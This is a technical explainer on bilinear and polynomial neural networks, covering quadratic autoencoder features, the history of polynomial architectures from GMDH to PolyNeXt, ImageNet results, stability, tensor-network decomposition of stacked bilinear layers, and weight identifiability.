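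Σₖₗ zₖzₗ⟨Qₖ, Qₗ⟩ − 2Σₖ zₖ² + ‖x‖⁴

where ⟨Qₖ, Qₗ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. With this shortcut, an autoencoder with 8,192 features trains in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

#### The shapes that features detect

An SAE feature is active when w·x exceeds a threshold, so its active region is a half-space (one side of a plane). The simplest quadratic feature, (w·x)², exceeds a threshold τ when w·x is above √τ or below −√τ, so it is active in two opposite half-spaces and inactive in the slab between them.

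Dooms and colleagues prove that, for random inputs, this makes quadratic features exponentially more selective than linear ones as the dimension grows. But the proof applies the same threshold τ to w·x and to its square. For inputs of length one, τ is below 1, so the squared feature is active only when the magnitude of w·x exceeds √τ, which is larger than τ. If both features required the same magnitude of w·x, the squared feature would be active twice as often, because it is active for both positive and negative values.

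The more useful difference between linear and quadratic features appears when they are combined. A sum of two linear functions is linear, so thresholding it again gives a half-space, whereas thresholding sums and differences of squares gives the ellipsoids and hyperboloids mentioned earlier. A sum of two squares is closer to an OR than to the detector for two directions together that Dooms and colleagues describe, because one large projection is enough to exceed the threshold. A combined feature can capture a circle with two squares, where an SAE would need several separate features.

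Some of the features found in Qwen 3.5 have such structure. In two hand-picked examples, one feature places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another gives "in" opposite signs depending on whether a time or a place follows. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, which used an earlier Qwen model, reports nonlinear structure in about half of roughly 50 candidates, though most concepts looked linear.

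#### Reconstruction and lost signs

Dooms and colleagues compared the reconstruction error of the bilinear autoencoders with that of an SAE that activates 32 features per token. The SAE reconstructs x rather than xxᵀ, so they calculated the error its output would produce in xxᵀ, which is about twice the error in x. Most bilinear autoencoders did better on this measure in most layers. The measure favours the bilinear autoencoders because they were trained on it and the SAE was not. They also have no hard limit on active features, so all 8,192 can contribute to a reconstruction.

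Switching to xxᵀ loses the overall sign of x, because x and −x give the same matrix. Relative signs survive, since xᵢxⱼ is negative when the two entries have opposite signs. Dooms and colleagues see an advantage in this when both directions along a line represent one concept, which would take an SAE two features. In other cases the sign matters. For example, the not-good and not-bad features in the negation circuit have almost opposite directions, and a single squared feature along that line would respond equally to both. Appending a constant 1 to x, as for biases, would restore the sign because the matrix would then include x itself. PolySAE avoids the problem because its encoder stays linear. According to Tarasov and colleagues, the products in its decoder add only about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 small.

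The autoencoder learned its features from about 8 million tokens of text, and Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing these features changes the model's behaviour. The SwiGLU layers of Qwen 3.5 have no formula that separates each feature's contribution to the next layer's output. If the next layer were bilinear, connecting the features to it would be easy. Its output along a direction with interaction matrix Q would be linear in xxᵀ, so feature k would contribute zₖ⟨Q, Qₖ⟩, with no interactions between features.

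## Polynomial networks from sigma-pi units to Π-nets

Stacks of bilinear layers are polynomial networks, which engineers were building by the early 1970s. The main difficulty was that a polynomial in many inputs has too many coefficients to store, and most of the designs below address this problem.

### What counts as a polynomial network

In a polynomial network, every output is a polynomial of the inputs. An output of degree n has the form

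y = β + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

and ends with products of n inputs. A bilinear layer with biases stops after the quadratic term. The definition concerns only the function, so networks with quite different designs can satisfy it.

Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for networks whose neurons raise their inputs to a fixed power. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues define it this way in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025), and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar definition. When the power is two, two of these neurons can replace one bilinear unit, because a product can be written as a difference of two squares, as in the AND example.

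Other papers use the term more loosely, for networks that combine products with ordinary activation functions. According to *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022), the output of such a network is only piecewise polynomial. Different regions of the input space have different polynomials, which is the same problem as in the two-neuron ReLU layer.

Two older kinds of model also compute polynomials. A factorisation machine, common in recommender systems, gives each input i a learned vector vᵢ and uses the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ as the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. This produces a quadratic with low-rank coefficients, but the model has no stacked layers. A kernel method with a polynomial kernel predicts with Σₘ cₘ(xₘ·x + 1)ⁿ, where the xₘ are training examples. This is a polynomial of degree n, but training adjusts only the cₘ, and prediction requires the stored examples.

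### Counting the coefficients

A polynomial of degree n in d inputs has (d + n)! / (d! n!) coefficients. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a single output has 308,505 coefficients at degree 2, about 81 million at degree 3 and 16 billion at degree 4. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so even a quadratic has 11.3 billion coefficients per class.

Factorisation makes this manageable. For example, writing the cubic part as a sum of R products of three linear functions takes 3dR numbers. With 784 pixels and R = 100, that is 235,200 numbers instead of 81 million. The model can then represent only cubics that are sums of 100 such products. In a bilinear layer, the number of hidden units plays the role of R.

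### Early designs

Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, avoided large fits altogether. In the group method of data handling, each element of the network takes just two inputs and computes

a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xⱼ + a₃xᵢ² + a₄xⱼ² + a₅xᵢxⱼ

Least squares fits the six coefficients so that each element alone predicts the final target as well as possible. The method then scores every element on held-out data, discards the weak ones and passes the outputs of the rest to the next layer, which pairs them again. Ivakhnenko compared this process to plant breeding and demonstrated it on a model of the British economy.

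Each layer doubles the polynomial's degree, because a quadratic function of quadratics has degree four and the next layer reaches eight. The polynomials of up to the sixty-fourth degree that Ivakhnenko mentions therefore take six layers. The paper's editor mistakenly wrote in a preface that each layer raises the degree by two. The method suits problems with few inputs, but Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues point out in *Π-nets* (2020) that it does not scale to data with many dimensions, because someone has to choose the inputs of each element beforehand. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels to choose from for the first layer alone.

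Sigma-pi units, which date from 1986, compute a weighted sum of products of small groups of inputs. Their purpose was gating. When two inputs are multiplied, a 0 in one blocks the other and a 1 lets it through unchanged, much like the gate in a GLU. One unit's output can also act as an adjustable weight on the connection between two others. A unit that included every pair of inputs would need as many weights as a full quadratic has coefficients, so the designer must pick a few products in advance.

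In 1987, Giles and Maxwell reduced the number of weights in such higher-order networks by building in known symmetries. If a network should respond the same way to a pattern wherever it occurs, the weight on xᵢxⱼ can depend only on the offset (distance and direction) from i to j. The network then needs one weight per offset instead of one per pair. This method only helps when the designer knows of a symmetry.

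Shin and Ghosh's pi-sigma network of 1991 reversed the order of operations, adding first and multiplying afterwards. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, a survey of networks that multiply entry by entry, give its formula. For a single output it is

y = σ((w₁·x + b₁)(w₂·x + b₂) ⋯ (w_J·x + b_J))

The network has only J(d + 1) weights and biases, or 2,355 for a product of three sums over 784 pixels. But a single product can represent only a narrow range of functions. With J = 2 and without σ, the network is a single hidden unit of a bilinear layer with biases. Its interaction matrix has rank at most two, so it cannot compute x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Later versions added up several products, as a bilinear layer does, but before Π-nets researchers had tested them only on data with up to three dimensions.

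Cohen, Sharir and Shashua used products to study why depth helps. Their 2015 convolutional arithmetic circuits alternate weighted sums with products over neighbouring parts of an image. A shallow circuit stores the polynomial's coefficients as a plain sum of products, while a deep one stores them as a tree of small tensors. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) state in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* that, for almost every tensor with d indices that a tree of rank r can hold, the plain sum needs at least r^(d/2) terms. With 16 image regions and r = 10, that is 100 million terms. This result is about what deep circuits can represent, and training may not find functions that use this capacity.

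### Π-nets

Chrysos and colleagues brought polynomial networks to modern computer vision. They wanted to explain why StyleGAN, an image generator, improved on its predecessor by feeding its input into every layer instead of only the first. Their answer was that each injection multiplies the input into the result once more and so raises the degree of the polynomial. A Π-net does this deliberately. The simplest of their three versions starts from h₁ = U₁x and repeats the step

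hₙ = (Uₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁

until n reaches the chosen degree N. The output is then Ch_N + β. Two steps give

h₂ = (U₂x) ⊙ (U₁x) + U₁x

h₃ = (U₃x) ⊙ (U₂x) ⊙ (U₁x) + (U₃x) ⊙ (U₁x) + (U₂x) ⊙ (U₁x) + U₁x

With one input and every weight equal to 1, these are x² + x and x³ + 2x² + x. Multiplying h₂ by C gives a bilinear layer plus a linear term. The next step adds the cubic term and reuses the same matrices for the lower degrees. Because of this sharing, the recursion takes N matrices of input weights, while factorising each degree separately would take 1 + 2 + … + N.

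The expansion also factorises:

h₃ = (U₁x) ⊙ (1 + U₂x) ⊙ (1 + U₃x)

Each entry of h₃ is a pi-sigma unit without its activation function, and C adds these units up. The other two versions add another matrix at each step, as in hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ), so each entry of hₙ can depend on all the entries of hₙ₋₁.

Each step of the recursion raises the degree by only one. Chrysos and colleagues therefore also fed the output of one polynomial into another, which multiplies their degrees. Composing ten quadratics gives degree 1,024, which would take the recursion more than a thousand steps.

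In their first tests, Chrysos and colleagues removed the activation functions from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from 94.5% to 39.1%. Adding second-order products brought the accuracy close to the original. Higher-order products did somewhat worse, which they partly attribute to overfitting. Π-nets that compress and reconstruct 3D shapes had almost the same error with activation functions (0.476 mm) as without them (0.474 mm).

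Their result on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, is weaker evidence for polynomials. They reduced the error of the larger ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.9% by adding products, but they passed the second-order terms through a tanh function to keep training stable, so the network was not a polynomial. It was also 37% larger than the original.

### Accuracy on ImageNet since 2020

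Much of the later work had a practical motive. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on data that it cannot read, but it supports only addition and multiplication, which rules out ReLU. With this in mind, Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, designed MONet, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Its core layer is

C[(Ax) ⊙ (BDx) + Ax]

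This is the second-order Π-net with U₁ = A and U₂ split into two thin matrices, B and D. Cheng and colleagues also applied the design to systems that change over time, where the learned equation can be written out because the model is polynomial.

The table gives ImageNet accuracies for networks without activation functions. Many of them use layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. Nie (2025) points out in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* that a network with this division cannot be expanded into a polynomial, so the last column shows whether the trained network is a polynomial of its input.

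| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-net | 2020 | 12.3 | 65.2% | yes |
| R-PolyNet | 2023 | 12.3 | 70.2% | no |
| MONet, small | 2024 | 32.9 | 81.3% | no |
| Deep tree tensor network, small | 2025 | 12.3 | 77.2% | yes |
| Deep tree tensor network, large | 2025 | 35.9 | 82.4% | no |
| PolyNeXt, small, convolutional | 2026 | 26 | 82.7% | yes |
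| PolyNeXt, large, with attention | 2026 | 57 | 85.2% | no |

Some of this progress comes from longer training. The Π-net trained for 90 epochs. Nie's small network, with the same number of parameters, reached 71.8% after 90 epochs and 77.2% after 300.

The current best results come from Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*. They replaced the activation functions in a standard architecture with products, so that its MLP layers became bilinear layers followed by normalisation. The resulting large PolyNeXt model with attention and its conventional counterpart, CAFormer, both score 85.2% with about the same number of parameters. The large convolutional version scores 84.9%, compared with 84.5% for the conventional ConvFormer.

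Wang and colleagues also trained versions that are polynomials throughout. They report that the 82.7% in the table is 5 points above the best earlier polynomial network, a version of MONet, but that network had only 10 million parameters. The smallest PolyNeXt, with 6.4 million parameters, is a fairer comparison. It reaches 78.3%, which is 0.6 points above the same MONet.

### Degree and universality

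Under the usual universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. As stated in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026), the theorem assumes a non-polynomial activation function, so it does not cover polynomial networks. The assumption is needed because widening a polynomial layer never raises its degree. A single bilinear layer is quadratic however many hidden units it has. The best quadratic approximation to x³ between −1 and 1 is ¾x, which is off by as much as ¼, and adding units cannot reduce this error.

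Adding layers solves this because, with biases, a first bilinear layer can output both x and x², and a second can multiply them to give exactly x³. Polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes (the Stone–Weierstrass theorem). Bilinear networks are therefore universal approximators if their depth can grow, whereas ReLU networks need only grow in width.

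Each layer can double the degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. Without biases or shortcut connections, they produce only terms of that degree. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) consider this harmful because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. Appending a constant 1 to the input makes every degree up to 2^L available. Shortcut connections preserve lower-degree terms by adding a layer's input to its output. Deep tree tensor networks have shortcuts, so their outputs must include lower-degree terms, although Nie describes the outputs as having only terms of degree 2^L.

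A polynomial network's degree is a poor measure of how complicated its learned function is. The small MONet has 32 blocks, each of degree up to four, so without normalisation its degree could reach 4³², or about 2 × 10¹⁹. But its 33 million parameters can specify only a tiny fraction of the polynomials of that degree.

### Growth and stability

High degree makes a network sensitive to the size of its input. Scaling the input by a factor a multiplies the top-degree term of an L-layer bilinear network by a^(2^L). With five layers, the exponent is 32, so a 10% larger input makes this term about 21 times as large, and a 10% smaller input reduces it to about 3% of its original size. The output of a ReLU network without biases would change by 10% in either case, whatever its depth.

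For the same reason, polynomial networks have no global Lipschitz bound, meaning a fixed limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Even x² has none, because its slope grows with x. A limit does exist on a bounded set of inputs. For Π-nets of the form hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁), with one output, no biases and every input between −1 and 1, the survey by Chrysos and colleagues gives the bound

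N‖C‖ · ‖A₁‖‖S₁‖ · ‖A₂‖‖S₂‖ ⋯ ‖A_N‖‖S_N‖

where the bars denote a measure of each matrix's size. Keeping these sizes small during training can make the network more robust, but the bound may still be loose. If each pair contributes a factor of 2, ten steps already give 10,240‖C‖.

Training is also harder, because changing the weights of an early layer rescales the input to all later ones. In a ten-layer bilinear network, making the first layer's output 1% larger multiplies the top-degree term by about 163. Wang and colleagues observed such instabilities in their early experiments. They argue that earlier polynomial networks were kept shallow and wide to avoid them, and that these networks were limited more by being hard to train than by a lack of capacity. With the same number of parameters, their deeper networks scored up to 1.5 points higher than wider ones.

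Part of their remedy is to multiply each layer's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the running sum, with smaller starting values in deeper layers. Multipliers that start at 1 lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. Unrestricted multipliers with the original small starting values lowered it by only 0.5 points, so the starting values matter more than the limit. The multipliers do not depend on the input, so the network can remain a polynomial.

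Layer normalisation controls growth more directly, but the network is then no longer a polynomial. The fully polynomial PolyNeXt models instead use a kind of batch normalisation, which divides by statistics of the current batch during training and by stored constants afterwards. In the three models that Wang and colleagues compared, this change lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.9 points. The stored constants also control growth less reliably. They suit inputs like the training data, but an unusually large input still grows from layer to layer because the constants don't adjust to its size.

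## Stacked bilinear layers as tensor networks

An interaction matrix describes a bilinear layer exactly, but only in terms of that layer's inputs. In a stack, the inputs to every layer after the first are polynomials of the network's input. Someone who analyzes each layer separately can therefore describe them all correctly and still misunderstand the network.

### Two layers by hand

Take a first layer with two inputs and two outputs:

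h₁ = x₁² + x₂²

h₂ = x₁² − x₂²

The second layer has one output, y = h₁² − h₂². All three interaction matrices are diagonal, so neither layer multiplies two different inputs together. The first layer also suggests that x₁ matters on its own, because it affects both h₁ and h₂. Substituting the first layer into the second gives

y = (x₁⁴ + 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴) − (x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴) = 4x₁²x₂²

The fourth powers cancel, and only a product of the two inputs remains. The output is zero whenever x₁ or x₂ is zero, but neither layer's matrices show this.

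The second layer's eigenvectors do not help, because each one represents a quadratic function of the network's input. For example, one points along h₁, the squared length of the input, which matches no direction in input space, so we cannot draw it as a single picture. An eigenvector of a third layer represents a polynomial of degree four in the input.

Multiplying everything out worked here because the network is tiny. With 256 inputs and biases, one output has 33,153 coefficients after one layer, 186 million after two and 526 trillion after three. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022 to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders. Riggs (2026), in the discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, says that the attempt failed because of this exponential growth, and that the same approach would fail in bilinear transformers for the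 same reason.

The coordinates between layers are also arbitrary, because the next layer can undo any stretching or other invertible linear map applied to them. Physicists call this gauge freedom. The eigenvalues of a single layer are therefore a poor measure of importance until we fix the units of its input and output coordinates.

### Copies and trees

Researchers use diagrams to keep track of large products of tensors. Each tensor is a box with one wire per index, so a bilinear tensor has three wires. Joining two wires means multiplying the entries with matching indices and summing over that index, as in a matrix product. The unconnected wires are the indices of the result. *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* redraws the transformer framework of Elhage and colleagues in this notation.

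In a tensor network diagram, a bilinear layer P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) is drawn as three boxes, one for each matrix, with wires that meet at a dot. The dot is a tensor that multiplies Wx and Vx entrywise. Its entries are one where all three indices are equal and zero elsewhere. CompInterp, an online tutorial on these networks, calls this tensor a spider.

The layer is nonlinear only because the same x enters two of these wires. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and colleagues treat this copying as a separate step, the "cloning operator". If we treat the two copies as different inputs, the layer is linear in each, just as ab is linear in a and in b although a² is not linear in a.

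In a stack, the second layer needs two copies of the first layer's output. Each copy comes from its own copy of the first layer, which in turn needs two copies of x. Two layers, with tensors B₁ and B₂, therefore unfold into a tree:

```
              y
              |
              B₂
           /      \
         B₁        B₁
        /  \      /  \
       x    x    x    x
```

With L layers, the tree has 2^L copies of the input, and the first layer's tensor occurs 2^(L−1) times. All the tensors at one level are identical, so each layer needs to be stored only once. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* explains that storage therefore grows linearly with depth, while the order of the tensor the network represents grows exponentially. For three layers of width 256, the local tensors have about 50 million entries in total, and fewer in factored form. The full tensor has 256⁸ entries per output,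 or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

A tree also makes decomposition easier. Cutting any one wire splits it into two parts, so we can write the whole tensor as a product of two enormous matrices and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) at the cut. A bilinear layer stores its tensor as a sum of products of vectors, which is less convenient. According to Tarasov and colleagues, finding the smallest number of terms in such a sum is NP-hard, and a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. Dooms (2025) adds in *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* that such a sum needs far too many terms when a tensor has thousands of indices, whereas a tree combines only a few indices at a time.

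### Finding the important directions

Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It has a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers with biases, and a linear unembedding. Their ODT algorithm (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation) ranks the directions at each bond (the connection between two layers) by their importance to the whole network. It adapts the hierarchical SVD, an existing method for trees.

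A small example shows why the ranking has to be global. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and the second computes y = 0.001h₁² + h₂². The coefficient for h₁ is ten times the one for h₂ in the first layer, but only a thousandth of it in the second. Substituting gives y = 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, so in the whole network the h₂ term has the larger coefficient, by a factor of ten.

#### Orthogonalisation

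The algorithm goes through the layers from input to output. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then factors this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are orthonormal. It replaces the layer with Q and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer or, after the last layer, into the unembedding.

In the example, the first layer becomes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and the second becomes y = 0.1h₁² + h₂². This leaves the function unchanged but gives every layer below the unembedding a standard scale.

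#### Diagonalisation

The next step works down from the output. We cut a bond and write the network as a matrix, with one row for each value of the bond's index and one column for each combination of the other indices. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives the Gram matrix G. Each eigenvector of G is a direction at the bond, and its eigenvalue is that direction's contribution to the sum of the squared entries in the network's tensor.

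The algorithm never needs the enormous matrix, because an orthogonalised layer multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity, so everything below the cut cancels. It computes the first Gram matrix from the unembedding alone and each later one from the Gram matrix above it. Since all copies of a layer are identical, one calculation per layer is enough.

In the example, the Gram matrix between the layers has rows (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), so the direction for x₁² accounts for about 1% of the tensor's squared norm.

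#### Truncation

Finally, the algorithm keeps only the leading eigenvectors at each bond and multiplies them into the layers on either side, which makes the network narrower. In the example, dropping the weaker direction leaves y = x₂⁴, an error of about 10% relative to the whole tensor. Keeping only the strongest direction of the original first layer would instead leave y = 0.1x₁⁴ and lose almost all of the tensor.

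#### Cost

For a network with L layers of width h, the algorithm takes O(L·h⁴) time, because each flattened layer is an h × h² matrix. Memory grows as h³, and Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be a tighter limit than time for wide networks. At a width of 256, one layer's tensor has 17 million entries. At 4,096, a common width in language models with several billion parameters, it has 69 billion entries.

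### What the error bound covers

Truncation comes with a guarantee. The error here is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the difference between the two tensors, relative to the norm of the original. The unfolded tree has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds. If truncation discards at most a fraction

ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

of the squared size at each bond, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε. The paper prints this condition with the squared entries of the Gram matrices. That would compare fourth powers of the singular values and make the discarded part look too small, whereas the standard bound for trees uses the squares.

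The condition becomes much stricter with depth. To keep the error within 10%, a three-layer network can lose at most 0.07% at each bond, and a ten-layer network at most 0.0005%.

A second result, from *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014), is that truncating a tensor with the hierarchical SVD on a balanced tree with d indices gives an error at most √(2d − 3) times that of the best possible tensor of the same size. With eight inputs and one output, d = 9 and the factor is about 3.9. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a collection of open questions, reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known that generally improves on the standard bound for trees.

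These guarantees apply to the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. A small error in the weights can produce a large error in the output. For three layers, the output error can be as large as the weight error times the eighth power of the input's length. The norm also treats all directions in pixel space equally, including those that never vary in real images.

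The bound also treats the copies of the input as if they were different inputs. In the first example, y = h₁² − h₂², the algorithm would find two equally important directions between the layers and could not drop either. But the function equals (2x₁x₂)², so a network with a single hidden value could compute it. The two networks compute the same function only because all four copies of x are the same.

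Removing this difference would require averaging the tensor over every ordering of the copies. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* points out that this would destroy the tree, so researchers only average over swaps of the two inputs within each layer. Many important directions at a bond are therefore only weak evidence that the function is complicated, although having few is good evidence that it is simple.

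### A network trained on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a χ-net with three bilinear layers of width 256. They trained it on greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from street-level photographs. The network reached about 85% accuracy, roughly two points below a ReLU network of the same depth. A linear model reached only 23%, so the task requires some nonlinearity. They normalised activations by an average length during training and then folded that length into the weights, so the finished network is a polynomial.

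They compared the global decomposition with an ordinary SVD of each layer by measuring the effective dimension of each bond, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the weight.

| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers has low rank on its own. Most of the directions in them have little effect on the full network's tensor, but identifying these directions requires analyzing the layers together.

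The ODT numbers are very low because one direction, the constant 1 that supplies the biases, is so strong that it pulls the effective dimension down. The network may therefore use more than two or three patterns. Without the constant direction, the effective dimension is about 14 at every bond, which Dooms and colleagues take to reflect the complexity of the dataset.

#### Mostly linear layers

The constant is strong because the first two layers do little multiplication between features. Products with the constant, the linear terms, make up about 90% of the norm of these layers' interaction matrices, so the layers mostly add up patterns from the embedding. They are not exactly linear, since even if the 90% is a share of the squared norm, the remaining products have about a third of the total norm. The third layer is denser and combines many features.

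This makes the network easier to interpret, but also a less demanding test of the method. If two of the three layers are nearly linear, the network is close to a single bilinear layer, which researchers could already decompose. Consistent with this, a χ-net with only one bilinear layer reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for three. The experiment shows that the global decomposition can detect that a deep network has learned a shallow function, which an SVD of each layer misses, but it provides less evidence about networks that need their depth.

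#### Removing dimensions

Truncating about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and truncating about 90% reduced it slightly. Only a few dimensions contribute noticeably to the whole tensor's norm, so some directions that barely affect the norm must still matter for classification. The error bound does not capture this because it limits the error in the weights, not the change in loss.

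The loss also dipped when about 90% of the dimensions had been removed. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network may have a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail upsets the balance while removing all of it helps.

#### Patterns and digits

After the decomposition, we can view the rows of the embedding as images. The most important rows include edge detectors and rough digit shapes. The constant has its own direction, although the algorithm does not require this.

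To find which patterns the network uses to classify each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the eigenvectors of the third layer's interaction matrix for that digit. These eigenvectors are directions in the layer's own input space, but because the earlier layers are nearly linear, they could trace them back to pixels through the linear terms alone. The leading positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the next one like its most prominent stroke. The negative eigenvectors often show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a line that closes the top of a 5 and makes it look like a 9.

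In one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3. Someone who looked only at the top few features would have predicted the wrong digit.

The evidence that these patterns explain the network is mainly visual. Deleting the remaining products from the first two layers and measuring the accuracy would test the linear shortcut directly. Pearce and colleagues went beyond visual evidence for their single-layer classifiers by using eigenvectors to build masks that changed the model's answers.

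### Deeper stacks

Dooms and colleagues say their algorithm identified shallow circuits, and that deeper models may contain complex interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret comprehensively. The algorithm would still run on deeper models, because the computation it needs grows only linearly with depth. But it reduces only the number of directions at each bond, not the number of connections between them. Fourteen directions and a constant can form 120 pairs, and each pair can affect every direction in the next layer. In a network where all these products matter, each feature of the third layer would be a degree-four polynomial in the embedding's patterns, and no linear map could express it in terms of the pixels.

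The directions at each bond are also perpendicular, so the algorithm has the same problem with overlapping features as the single-layer method. CompInterp recommends combining the decomposition with methods that look for sparse features. It also proposes attaching a table of input examples to the bottom of the tree as another layer, which is possible because the table is a linear map from an example's index to its pixels. The same algorithm then ranks directions by their importance on those examples, though the result no longer comes from the weights alone.

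In later theoretical work by some of the same researchers, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that layers need not be the right units for an explanation, because depth is partly a choice of implementation. The SVHN network fits this view, since its three layers do roughly the work of one. Gauderis and colleagues propose searching for a rewritten network that computes the same function but takes less information to describe, and they name tensor networks as a possible way to automate the search. They also warn that splitting a network into simpler parts can make the diagram exponentially large, so that nobody can follow how the parts combine.

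Gauderis and colleagues expect the diagrams to stay manageable, citing a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into a moderate number of steps, each involving few variables. The theorem guarantees that such a description exists, but not that a trained network's weights follow it or that perpendicular directions at the layer boundaries would reveal it.

So far, the unfolded tree has been more useful for calculations than for direct inspection. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses a similar recursion over Gram matrices to measure how alike two networks are, including between checkpoints of a small language model with two layers of bilinear attention.

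## When two polynomial networks compute the same function

Many different weight settings can make a network compute the same function. An explanation read from the weights should not depend on which of these settings training produced, or two people studying equivalent networks could reach different conclusions. The problem also arises when measuring how much two networks differ, such as two checkpoints from one training run.

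### One function, many weights

The hidden unit (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has the weight rows w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). If we double w and halve v, the factors become 2x₁ + 2x₂ and ½x₁ − ½x₂, but their product does not change. A common way to compare networks is to list each one's weights as a vector and take the cosine similarity. The table shows this similarity for three weight changes that don't change the unit's function, along with the cosine similarities for the matrix wvᵀ and the interaction matrix Q.

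| Change | Similarity of weights | Similarity of wvᵀ | Similarity of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double w and halve v | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap w and v | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negate both w and v | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Raw weights fail all three tests, and in the last row they make the two units look like opposites. Multiplying the weights out into wvᵀ fixes two of the cases, but only the symmetric matrix Q passes all three. A whole layer allows further changes that leave its function the same, such as listing its hidden units in a different order.

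Comparing outputs instead of weights avoids the problem, but two networks can agree on every input in a test set and differ elsewhere.

### Symmetric tensors and polynomials

Q passes because the function determines it. If q(x) = xᵀQx, then for any two inputs x and y

xᵀQy = ½[q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y)]

Setting x and y to the i-th and j-th coordinate directions gives the entry Qᵢⱼ, so one could compute the whole matrix from the layer's outputs alone. For q = x₁x₂, the formula gives Q₁₂ = ½(1 − 0 − 0) = ½, as before.

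Mathematicians call this polarisation, and it works for every degree. For example, a tensor with three indices can store the coefficient of the cubic x₁²x₂ at position (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) or (2, 1, 1), or spread it unevenly over them, without changing the polynomial. Averaging the tensor over all orderings of its indices puts ⅓ at each of these three positions. This average is the symmetrised tensor, and each polynomial whose terms all have degree n corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor with n indices. Appending a constant 1 to the input extends the result to polynomials with lower-degree terms. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

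### When the function fixes the weights

The symmetrised tensor does not record which hidden units produced it. A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering and rescaling the units. In that case, the hidden units are a property of the function rather than of the particular training run.

The two squared features in Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ could not be identified from one output, but they could be with a second. This reflects a general difference between matrices and tensors with three or more indices. Borsoi and colleagues explain that a matrix has many decompositions into simple products, whereas such a tensor usually has only one with the smallest number of terms. That decomposition can be unique even when it has more terms than the tensor's dimensions. For a typical 100 × 100 × 100 tensor, it can be unique with up to roughly 3,300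 terms.

Usevich and colleagues used this to study deep networks whose units raise a weighted sum to a fixed power r. They call a network globally identifiable if, for almost all weights, only trivial changes to the weights leave the function the same. They call it finitely identifiable if, apart from trivial changes, at most finitely many other sets of weights give the same function.

Their main theorem reduces the deep case to the shallow one. A deep network is finitely identifiable if each pair of successive weight matrices, with the powers between them, forms a small network that is finitely identifiable. In this test, each small network is treated as having only as many inputs as the narrowest layer up to that point has units.

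For a small network with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, it is enough that

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

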